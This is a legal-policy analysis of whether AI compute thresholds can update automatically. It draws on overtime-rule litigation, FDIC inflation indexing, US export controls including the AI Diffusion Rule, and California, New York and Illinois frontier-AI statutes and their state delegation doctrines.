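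The Department of Labor used similar reasoning after it lost. In *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions for Executive, Administrative, Professional, Outside Sales* (2026), it put the old $684 minimum back into its regulations without taking comments, arguing that it was exercising no discretion. That was an easier case, because the courts had already restored the old figure and the Department was only correcting the text.

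Under this test, a fixed schedule would need no further public comment, because commenters would have seen every future threshold at the start. The overtime rule's steps to $844 and $1,128 were a short schedule like this. Jordan rejected them because they were too high, not for lack of public comment.

A re-estimated index would be arithmetic only if the regulation specified which models and tests to compare, which statistical method to use and how to handle missing data. If staff chose new tests each year, developers would have good reason to dispute their choices, and a court would probably treat the new threshold as a new rule. A reproduction-cost rule would be the hardest to present as arithmetic, because it depends on a hypothetical developer.

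An agency could avoid the dispute by using the formula only to prepare a proposal. Each year it would calculate a threshold, take comments on it and then adopt it. *Texas* leaves this option open, but the process takes time. Even if it took only six months, the fastest estimate Van Arsdale and Frazier collected, a threshold meant to halve every year would be about 41% too high when it took effect.

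### An appeal that nobody finished

A second Texas court vacated the overtime rule in the *Flint Avenue* case on 30 December 2024. The Department appealed both rulings but began to reconsider the rule after the change of administration. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) put the first appeal on hold. The Department gave up its defence in May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Drops Defense of Biden-Era Overtime Expansion* (2026) reported, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed both appeals that week.

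No appeals court has ruled on the index. District court opinions do not bind other judges, so a court in Washington or California could read similar words differently. But a developer with a place of business in Texas could presumably sue there even if the agency's offices were elsewhere, and Jordan vacated the overtime rule for the whole country, as Fifth Circuit precedent generally requires.

### Bank thresholds that index themselves

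A year after *Texas*, another agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted an automatic index. The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, and it uses asset size to decide which banks owe certain duties, such as independent audits. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, in force since January 2026, raised many of these thresholds to reflect past inflation and indexed most of them to a consumer price index. The indexed thresholds rise every two years, or sooner if prices have risen more than 8% since the last change. Under the July 2025 proposal, the FDIC would publish each new figure as a final rule without notice and comment, and would not lower thresholds when prices fell.

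The FDIC's reasoning is nearly the opposite of Jordan's. The FDIC wrote that if a threshold stays the same while prices rise, small banks become subject to duties meant for larger ones, although they have not grown in real terms or become riskier. In its view, an index keeps the original policy in place. Most commenters supported the change, but some said automatic adjustments would be unpredictable, and several wanted the FDIC to use economic output instead of prices. The choice of index was a policy decision, which the FDIC made once, after comment.

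Unlike the overtime index, an older one in banking is still in use. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in the areas where they operate, and in 2005 bank regulators adopted a formula that adjusts the Act's definitions of small banks for changes in prices. According to the FDIC, regulators applied the formula for 2026 after the price index had risen by 2.51% in a year.

These examples show that automatic indexes are an ordinary part of federal regulation, but they are weak evidence that a court would uphold a falling compute threshold. Banks have little reason to sue when a rising threshold frees them from duties, whereas a falling compute threshold imposes duties on developers, as the overtime rule did on employers. The FDIC also does not have to estimate the consumer price index, because the government publishes it every month for many other purposes, but no comparable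 official figure exists for algorithmic progress.

The FDIC also limits its index to thresholds that it created itself. It accepts that only Congress can change a number that Congress wrote into law, such as the $250 billion threshold for stress tests. The same limit applied to the EPA in *Utility Air*.

### How far a power to define a term goes

Congress had expressly given the Department the power to define terms. Under *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended *Chevron* deference, such a power only partly protects an agency's choices from judges. Judges decide for themselves where the power ends, but within those limits the agency may choose, as long as it reasons properly from its evidence.

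In *Mayfield*, Robert Mayfield, who ran thirteen fast-food restaurants in Austin, argued that the Department could not use salary at all to decide who was exempt from overtime, because Congress had written only about duties. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod of the Fifth Circuit wrote that a definition can combine several traits, as "bachelor" combines being a man with being unmarried. She reasoned that the word "executive" suggests status and pay as well as duties, so the Department could require a minimum salary. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Application to the Honorable Samuel A. Alito, Jr* (2025), in which Mayfield's lawyers asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review, includes the opinion as an exhibit.

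Elrod then said that an agency may use a proxy, a trait that is easier to check than the one Congress chose, but only within limits. If the proxy "frequently yields different results", the agency is replacing Congress's term rather than defining it. Elrod thought salary and duties were closely enough linked to pass, though she acknowledged that it is difficult to say how accurate a proxy must be. Mayfield had not challenged the $684 figure itself.

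Jordan had to answer that question for the higher figures. Using the Department's data, he compared workers' pay with what they did:

| Weekly pay | Share whose duties qualified for the exemption |
|---|---|
| Under $684 | About 20% |
| $684 to $942 | 42% |
| $942 to $1,128 | About 51% |
| All pay under $1,128 | 38% |

The Department defended the 38% figure by pointing out that most workers below the new minimum did not have qualifying duties. Jordan thought the minimum was still far too inaccurate. He noted that from 1958 the Department had tried to exclude no more than about 10% of qualifying employees, and said the new rule excluded at least three times as many.

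The two percentages measure different things, however. The 10% limit was a share of the employees with qualifying duties in whichever region, industry or type of town paid least, while the 38% is a share of everyone below the new minimum. By the figures in Jordan's opinion, about 30 million salaried office workers had qualifying duties, and 4.8 million of them (16%) earned less than $1,128. The share would be higher in low-paid areas, so the rule might have failed the old test too, but by less than Jordan suggested.

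He applied the same reasoning to the $844 minimum. The Department had calculated that figure by applying its 2019 method to newer data, and had taken comments on it. He still struck it down, because he estimated that at least a third of the workers it newly affected had qualifying duties. An update can therefore fail the proxy test even if the agency follows its formula and every required procedure.

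### Compute as a proxy for capability

Whether this test applies to compute depends on what Congress writes. If a statute covers any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute, compute is the trait Congress chose, not a proxy. The test becomes a problem if Congress instead covers models "capable of giving serious help with biological weapons" and lets an agency define that phrase, and the agency uses a compute threshold as a proxy.

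Compute and capability clearly can diverge, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed. The harder question is whether they diverge "frequently", and the answer depends on how the agency uses the threshold. Take some invented figures:

| Training compute | Models with the capability | Models without it |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 60 | 40 |
| Below the threshold | 20 | 4,980 |

If the full duties apply to every model above the threshold, 40% of the regulated models lack the capability that Congress cared about, slightly more than the 38% that Jordan rejected. The agency could instead use compute only to decide which models to test, and impose the other duties only on those that prove capable. Compute alone would then decide the outcome only for models below the threshold, and it would wrongly exempt 20 of those 5,000, or 0.4%.

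This second design resembles the Department's original use of salary as a rough first filter, followed by a closer test. It also matches Heim and Koessler's view of what a compute threshold is for. Someone who wanted stricter regulation could still object that the filter misses 20 of the 80 capable models (25%), but they might struggle to show the personal injury needed to sue.

As methods improve, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models, so an agency has a good reason under *Mayfield* to update it. But lowering the threshold can bring in weak models from developers that still use old methods. An agency would have to check for both kinds of error at each revision, with much less data than the Department of Labor, which had surveys covering tens of millions of workers. With only a few hundred large models to compare, an agency defending its proxy's accuracy and a challenger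 disputing it might find their cases equally hard to prove.

Training compute would be an even weaker proxy under a statute about "risk", because a model's risk also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, neither of which affects its training compute.

The word "frontier" could cause a different problem. If Congress regulated "frontier models" and let an agency define them, the agency might choose a compute threshold that falls over time so that it keeps covering models as capable as a 2027 model. After some years, that threshold would cover models far behind the leaders. A developer could argue that "frontier" means the most advanced models, and that the agency had replaced the word instead of defining it. The word's ordinary meaning would support an agency that kept raising the threshold to cover only the leaders.

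### Wording that would answer the objections

Congress could remove most of these grounds with a few sentences. In the examples below, the Secretary is the head of whichever department runs the index:

| Objection in *Texas* | Possible wording in a compute statute |
|---|---|
| The Department had to act "from time to time by regulations" | "The Secretary shall recalculate the threshold by 1 March each year." |
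| Congress had not authorised an index | "The threshold is 10^26 FLOP divided by the efficiency gain since 1 January 2027." |
| The index ignored the trait Congress chose | "The efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for the listed capabilities has fallen." |
| Updates skipped notice and comment | "The Secretary shall adopt the method of calculation after notice and comment. Section 553 of title 5 does not apply to a threshold calculated by that method." |
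| The proxy replaced the statutory term | "A covered model is one trained with at least the threshold amount of compute." |

The reference to section 553, the notice-and-comment provision, must be explicit, because a later statute can override the Administrative Procedure Act only if it does so expressly. A phrase such as "the threshold shall adjust automatically" would help, but a challenger could still argue that the agency must take comments on each new figure.

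The last sentence in the table uses the term "covered model" to avoid the argument about "frontier", and it makes compute the legal test. If Congress preferred to regulate capability, it could state that the Secretary may use compute as a first filter, and let a developer above the threshold avoid the duties by showing that its model lacks the listed capabilities. That would reduce the errors that troubled Jordan, but the agency would need reliable tests and the staff to run them.

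Even a well-drafted exemption from notice and comment would cover only the method the agency had adopted. Once every new model passes the chosen tests, that method no longer measures progress, and the agency must put a new one through notice and comment. The statute should therefore specify which threshold applies until the new method is ready. The simplest choice is to keep the last one.

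## Export controls on computers and model weights: thresholds largely shielded from review

Under US export controls, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Starting in the late 1990s, BIS and its predecessor repeatedly raised the limits on supercomputer exports. In January 2025, BIS issued what appears to be the first federal rule with a training-compute threshold that would update automatically. BIS did not have to take comments first, and developers would have had little chance of overturning the threshold in court.

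### Supercomputer limits

In the 1990s the government rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the government of any sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China and Russia. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*, they then needed a licence if any of five officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, objected in writing.

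The Act let the President choose a different level, but he first had to send Congress a report and wait. The level changed four times in little more than a year:

| Notification level (MTOPS) | In force from | Wait after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Act of November 1997 | None, since Congress set it |
| 6,500 | January 2000 | About 180 days |
| 12,500 | August 2000 | 180 days |
| 28,000 | 26 February 2001 | 180 days |
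| 85,000 | 20 March 2001 | 60 days |

The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called, announced the first of these increases, and the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records the last. Over the whole period, the level doubled about every seven and a half months. The 28,000 level lasted 22 days because Congress had shortened the waiting period before increases took effect, so the next increase followed soon after.

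In the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the government explained that it raised the level because computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS were so widely available that 28,000 was a "realistic and enforceable control level". That reason would not justify raising a threshold meant to track capability, because wider availability makes a dangerous capability harder to control but no less dangerous.

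The procedure would work for raising or lowering a threshold. A threshold that should halve every year would be about 12% too high after a 60-day wait, much less than the error that ordinary rulemaking would cause. Congress would not have to vote, but it would have time to pass a law if it objected. The wait could be longer around the end of a Congress, because *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* excludes from the 60 days any period after either house has adjourned for good.

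A separate limit followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on which military and dual-use goods to control. The group revised its list in December 2002. According to the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), BIS raised the American limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS a year later. The international list did not change American law until BIS issued a rule.

By then, composite theoretical performance was also failing as a measure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes it as hard to calculate and poor at ranking newer designs. Buyers could also link ordinary machines into powerful clusters. The Wassenaar governments adopted a new measure, "adjusted peak performance", in December 2005, and BIS adopted it in April 2006.

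The 1997 Act let the President set another "composite theoretical performance level", which on its face allows a new number but not a new measure. The government treated the Act as covering both. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, it again sent Congress a report before raising the limit under the new measure in 2011. Exporters gained from most of these changes and had little reason to object. A developer who became regulated because of a new measure would have more reason to object, so a compute statute should expressly let the agency replace the measure as well as the number.

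### The AI Diffusion Rule

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could have used an exception if they met security conditions. For most other destinations, the bureau would normally have refused a licence. The rule put no new limits on foreign customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

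BIS chose 10^26 partly because weaker models were already available around the world. It expected stronger ones to follow, so it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If R(t) is the number of operations needed to do that, the threshold was in effect:

T(t) = the larger of 10^26 and R(t)

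This is a reproduction-cost rule whose reference model changes. The threshold would rise when someone published a better model, fall when training methods improved, and never drop below 10^26 operations. If a company in any country published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, an American developer could freely export an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even though BIS had taken no action.

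BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. The clause did not fully match this reasoning because it compared amounts of compute rather than the models themselves. If better methods later cut R(t) to 1.5 × 10^26, the American model would apparently need a licence again, even though the published model would still be free and better. BIS could have avoided this by comparing capabilities or by fixing R(t) at the date of training.

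Developers could decide for themselves whether the exemption applied. They could rely on guidance on BIS's website or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a ruling. But BIS wrote that leading closed developers got more capability from the same compute than open developers did, so R(t) depended on whose methods the calculation assumed.

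The clause was never tested in practice. In January 2025 nobody knew of a published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold would have started at 10^26. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

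### What replaced it

The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have sent the press release to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel new rules through a fast-track procedure.

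By the same reasoning, BIS would probably have had to send Congress any general guidance announcing a new value of R(t). If developers worked out the value themselves, BIS would have had nothing to send. The clause could then have changed who needed a licence without a BIS decision, public comment or a report to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The new rule removed the control on model weights and added one on computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster describes no formula for updating this limit. An A100 chip is rated at about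 5,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 2,400 A100s, which would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

The government has also controlled AI models without a threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving foreign nationals access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. The order cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic disabled access to the two models, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. The dates are from Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending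 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the Anthropic order instead covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. For a developer, even a badly drafted threshold would be more predictable than an order that names its models.

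### Which claims a court could hear

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main basis for these controls. Section 1762 exempts BIS's work under the Act from notice and comment, and BIS relied on that exemption to issue the Diffusion Rule without first proposing it. The section also exempts this work from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets people sue agencies for unreasonable decisions. A developer therefore could not challenge the choice of benchmarks in R(t) as arbitrary and capricious, which would probably be its best claim against a domestic index.

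Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because they assume that Congress did not mean to bar them unless it clearly said so. They can also hear claims that BIS exceeded its statutory power, but these are very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" in football. The D.C. Circuit heard one in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), from a Chinese textile maker that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court agreed that the Act ruled out an ordinary suit, so the company had to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the Act. The court thought the company was unlikely to succeed.

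Applied to a moving export threshold, these rules would probably work out as follows:

| Complaint | Could a court hear it? |
|---|---|
| BIS took no public comments | No |
| BIS used misleading benchmarks | No, unless the choice broke an explicit limit in the Act |
| BIS regulated something other than exports | Yes, as a claim that it exceeded its power |
| Developers cannot tell what the threshold is | Yes, as a due-process claim |
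| Congress delegated too much | Yes, under the nondelegation doctrine |

The Act says that export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". A developer could argue that a threshold that depends on other developers' future models is not predictable. But the Act also calls for flexibility, and a court would probably not treat either predictability or flexibility as a mandatory limit.

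The due-process claim looks stronger because breaking export rules can be a crime, and a developer would have had to estimate R(t) from benchmarks that the rule did not name. BIS would answer that anyone in doubt could ask it for a ruling. Asking would help most developers, though perhaps not one that had exported its weights lawfully before R(t) fell.

A challenger could also invoke free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption software online despite export controls, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are harder to describe as speech, because people do not write or read them. The claim would also have been weaker against the Diffusion Rule than against a broader control, because the rule exempted published weights.

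### Is delegation different in foreign affairs?

The main authority for looser limits on delegation is an export case, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In 1934 Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. A company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia argued that this was an unconstitutional delegation. The Supreme Court upheld it, though it had struck down two domestic delegations the year before.

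Justice Sutherland reasoned that the President has foreign-affairs powers of his own, so Congress is not simply handing over its own authority when it gives him discretion in that area. He also thought the President needs to act quickly and on confidential information, which Congress cannot easily put into a detailed statute. Justice Kavanaugh took a similar view of national security in the telephone-fund case. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court applied the argument to export controls, rejecting a claim that an earlier export law delegated too much power by cutting off judicial review.

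The opposing argument starts from the Constitution's text, which gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The President commands the armed forces and negotiates with other governments, but the text gives him no independent power to license private software sales. On this view, export controls are closer to tariffs than to diplomacy, and in *J. W. Hampton* the Court judged a tariff by the same test it uses for domestic laws. The Supreme Court has also retreated from Sutherland's broadest language, notably in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), and its February 2026 tariff ruling went against the President even though it concerned foreign trade.

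The second argument seems to explain better who holds the power over trade. It still probably would not defeat an export threshold, because Congress directed BIS in the 2018 Act to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, and to preserve American technological leadership. Those instructions are at least as specific as many that courts have upheld for domestic agencies. The dispute would matter more under Justice Gorsuch's stricter test, because a judge would have to decide whether a limit on exporting model weights falls within the executive's own foreign-affairs powers.

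### Could a domestic safety threshold use the same shelter?

The 2018 Act's exemption covers only actions taken under that Act, and a duty to test a model before selling it to Americans is not an export control. If BIS put such a duty into its export regulations, developers would have a strong claim that the agency had exceeded its power, though such claims are rarely strong.

BIS has treated domestic reporting thresholds and export-control thresholds differently. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define the models and computing clusters that companies must report, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis", as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes. BIS proposed that reporting rule in September 2024 and asked for comments, but never finished it. In January 2025 it issued the Diffusion Rule, which imposed much heavier duties, without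 proposing it first.

The Administrative Procedure Act separately exempts any agency's foreign-affairs functions from notice and comment. Some courts accept this exemption only if public comment would itself cause clearly undesirable international consequences. A domestic threshold would seldom meet that test, even if foreign governments cared about the result. Rules issued under the exemption are also still subject to judicial review.

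Export controls can still have large domestic effects. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which is how the Anthropic order applied to people already in the country. BIS could also attach conditions to licences. The Diffusion Rule required security measures for its main exception for model weights, and a later rule might require tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Since most large developers serve foreign customers, many would probably run the tests on every model. But the further a condition moved from foreign threats towards consumer safety, the more easily a developer could argue that BIS was no longer controlling exports.

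Congress can more directly write an exemption into a domestic statute, as it did for dangerous drugs. The Attorney General could add a new drug to the controlled list without following the usual procedure if this was necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary listing could last up to a year, with a possible six-month extension, and nobody could sue over it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this in *Touby v. United States* (1991), noting that a defendant could still challenge the temporary listing at trial and that courts could review a permanent one.

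A compute statute could likewise let an agency respond to a sudden advance in training methods by immediately lowering the threshold for up to a year while it prepared an ordinary rule. The comparison would be weaker if the agency used this power for every annual update, because each temporary threshold would expire just as the next one began, and no court would ever review a permanent one.

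## California and New York: who may change the number, and fair notice

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted safety duties for developers of the most advanced models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. All three set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California and New York leave any change in that number to their legislatures, though California nearly chose otherwise in 2024.

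| Text | Threshold | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate version (May 2024) | 10^26, or enough compute to match a 2024 model trained above 10^26 | Better training methods, with no official decision |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027, for the compute figure only |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
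| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | The legislature, after a yearly report |

### What the state laws allow

The final version of SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation before 2027 and every year after, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. If the agency missed the first deadline, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force until it acted.

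The agency would have had less power than this suggests, because a model also had to pass a cost test, and only the legislature could change that test's $100 million threshold. When *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* appeared, a run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than that, so the cost test excluded nobody. But computing gets cheaper. Suppose $100 million buys 8 × 10^25 FLOP at first and the price halves every two years. After four years it buys 3.2 × 10^26, so a run of 2 × 10^26 costs less than $100 million and is exempt. The agency could then cut its compute threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models. The final version would therefore probably have raised the effective threshold as chips got cheaper, whereas the May version would have lowered it as methods improved.

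SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, does not let any agency change the compute threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. The California Department of Technology invited public input until the end of May 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department does not appear to have published a recommendation by early December 2026. The State of California's register of agency reports lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

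The department may well recommend a higher number. Its task is to keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the legislature mentioned in its findings avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind that frontier. The legislature also noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may be needed then. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sees the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", in which more and more models cross 10^26. Only a handful do today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. So California has a procedure for updating its threshold, but the procedure's stated purpose does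 not fit any of the three falling designs.

A recommendation changes nobody's duties, so letting the department make one delegates no lawmaking power. But if the legislature adopted the first recommendation during 2027, the new number would ordinarily not take effect until January 2028. If the threshold should halve every year, a number that was right when the department reported would by then be twice as high as it should be.

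New York reached a similar position. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's and replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) assigns an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. From 2028 the office must report yearly to the governor and legislative leaders, with "recommended updates to this article, if any".

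Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with an act that also requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

President Trump issued an executive order in late 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Only a federal statute or a valid federal regulation could override these acts, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that pre-empts it.

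### State delegation rules

The federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind state legislatures. State courts apply their own constitutions, and some are stricter about delegation than the Supreme Court. In *Askew v. Cross Key Waterways* (1978), Florida's highest court struck down a law that let officials choose which areas of "critical state concern" to protect, because the legislature had not said which mattered most. A Florida statute telling an agency to regulate "the AI models of greatest concern" would probably fail for the same reason. Under *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), Illinois courts expect a statute to identify the people and activities it may cover, the harm it is meant to prevent and the general means available to the agency. A statute that let an agency move a compute threshold without limit would be weakest on identifying the people and activities covered.

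California's leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), concerned a minimum wage level that would update automatically. Residents of Alhambra proposed an ordinance that would pay the city's firefighters at least the average of what Los Angeles city and Los Angeles County paid theirs. Opponents said this would let two other governments set Alhambra's wages. The California Supreme Court upheld the proposal. It held that the lawmaking body must settle the truly fundamental issues itself and provide safeguards against abuse of whatever it delegates. Alhambra's voters would settle the fundamental issue, which was parity with Los Angeles. The safeguard was that the two Los Angeles governments had to pay their own firefighters the wages they set, which gave them a reason not to set those wages too high.

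California courts care less about whether a statute gives an agency detailed instructions than about whether it guards against misuse of the agency's power. The fixed $100 million test in the final SB 1047 was a good safeguard because no regulation could extend the bill to models that cost less to train. A re-estimated index would need a similar safeguard, and either a statutory floor or a duty to publish the data behind each figure would be enough. Like Congress, California's legislature would still have to choose the capability that the index tracks.

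New York's courts look harder at what the agency did. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules from the Public Health Council, which had a very broad statutory power over public health. The court left the statute alone and held that the council had crossed from administration into policymaking. Four circumstances persuaded it:

- The council had balanced health against economic interests, with exemptions for bars and small restaurants that had no health rationale.
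- It had written a complete set of rules on a clean slate, without legislative guidance.
- The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject.
- The rules had not required the council's special expertise in health.

*Boreali* would be a serious obstacle if the office in New York's financial department tried to lower the 10^26 threshold itself. The RAISE Act authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider additional reporting requirements. Neither power refers to the threshold, and the legislature listed updates among the things the office may recommend. A rule lowering the number would therefore contradict the statute, even before a court considered *Boreali*'s four circumstances. A rule clarifying how to count training compute would be safer.

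If New York's legislature gave the office an express power over the number, an index would fare better under the *Boreali* test than open-ended discretion. The office would be using expertise and following a policy the legislature chose if it measured algorithmic progress, but it would be repeating the council's mistake if it lowered the threshold and exempted startups to protect local jobs. The legislature has already made one such choice itself, by exempting accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

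New York's courts let agencies set numbers. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the state's Court of Appeals upheld a health department rule that stopped providers from spending more than $199,000 of state money on an executive's pay. It struck down a further limit that covered pay from other sources, because the legislature had been concerned with how public funds were used. The court focused less on the size of the number than on whether the rule stayed within the legislature's purpose.

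### Borrowing another body's future figures

A state could avoid measuring algorithmic progress by adopting whatever threshold the federal government or a research group publishes next. Adopting an existing figure is easy to defend because legislators can read it before they vote, which they cannot do with a future figure.

*Kugler* suggests that California would allow some borrowing of this kind, and a later case went further. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer, and the state must list chemicals that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a body in France, identifies as carcinogens. Monsanto objected when the agency's classification of the weedkiller glyphosate triggered a listing. In *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), a California appeals court rejected Monsanto's delegation claim because voters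 had made the basic policy choice and the agency's own scientific procedures guarded against abuse.

*Monsanto* could support a statute that adopted a research group's efficiency estimates if the group published its methods and made the estimates for general scientific purposes. That support would be weaker if the group made them mainly to move the California threshold. In *Kugler*, Los Angeles had to pay for any raises it gave its own firefighters, whereas a research group loses nothing when its estimate brings more developers under the law.

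California courts have been warier of statutes that adopt another government's future laws. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the state's Supreme Court considered whether a California land law still gave Japanese citizens rights under a treaty that the United States had since ended. The court read the land law as adopting the treaty as it stood when the law passed, and warned that a reference that followed later changes would raise a delegation problem. A threshold defined as "the figure in federal law, as amended from time to time" would face that objection, though it has a reasonable chance of surviving under *Kugler*.

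Historically, New York law has been even less favorable to standards that update themselves. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), the state's highest court rejected a statute that turned federal industry codes into state law, including codes written after the statute passed. The US Supreme Court struck down the same kind of codes in *Schechter*. The state constitution also forbids an act from adopting existing law by reference instead of setting out the text. In 1959 voters added an exception that lets income taxes follow federal definitions of income as Congress changes them, but there is no such exception for AI. A private group's figure is not a law, so the constitutional clause would not directly apply, but the reasoning in *Darweger* might.

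SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty by requiring a state decision before a federal rule changes what the act requires of developers. The Department of Technology must align its recommendation with a definition in a federal law or regulation, where that is consistent with the act's purposes, but the legislature decides whether to adopt it. The act handles incident reports in a similar way. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard as a substitute for the state's, but must withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer as strict.

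The alignment duty may have little effect for now. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal executive order creating a voluntary regime for frontier models left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency. A figure set under a voluntary regime is probably neither a law nor a regulation, so the department would probably not have to align with it. If the figure counts as federal guidance, the department would have to take it into account.

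### What counts as fair notice

Under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, courts strike down state laws that are too vague. A law must let people of ordinary intelligence work out what it requires and give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, since companies can be expected to consult the law and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal, or when the law punishes only people who knew they were breaking it.

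By these standards the state acts are fairly safe. Developers' violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each in California, and in New York up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a startup that misjudged the threshold would have duties under the acts but would not face the fines. An export rule with criminal penalties, like the one behind the AI Diffusion Rule, needs to be clearer.

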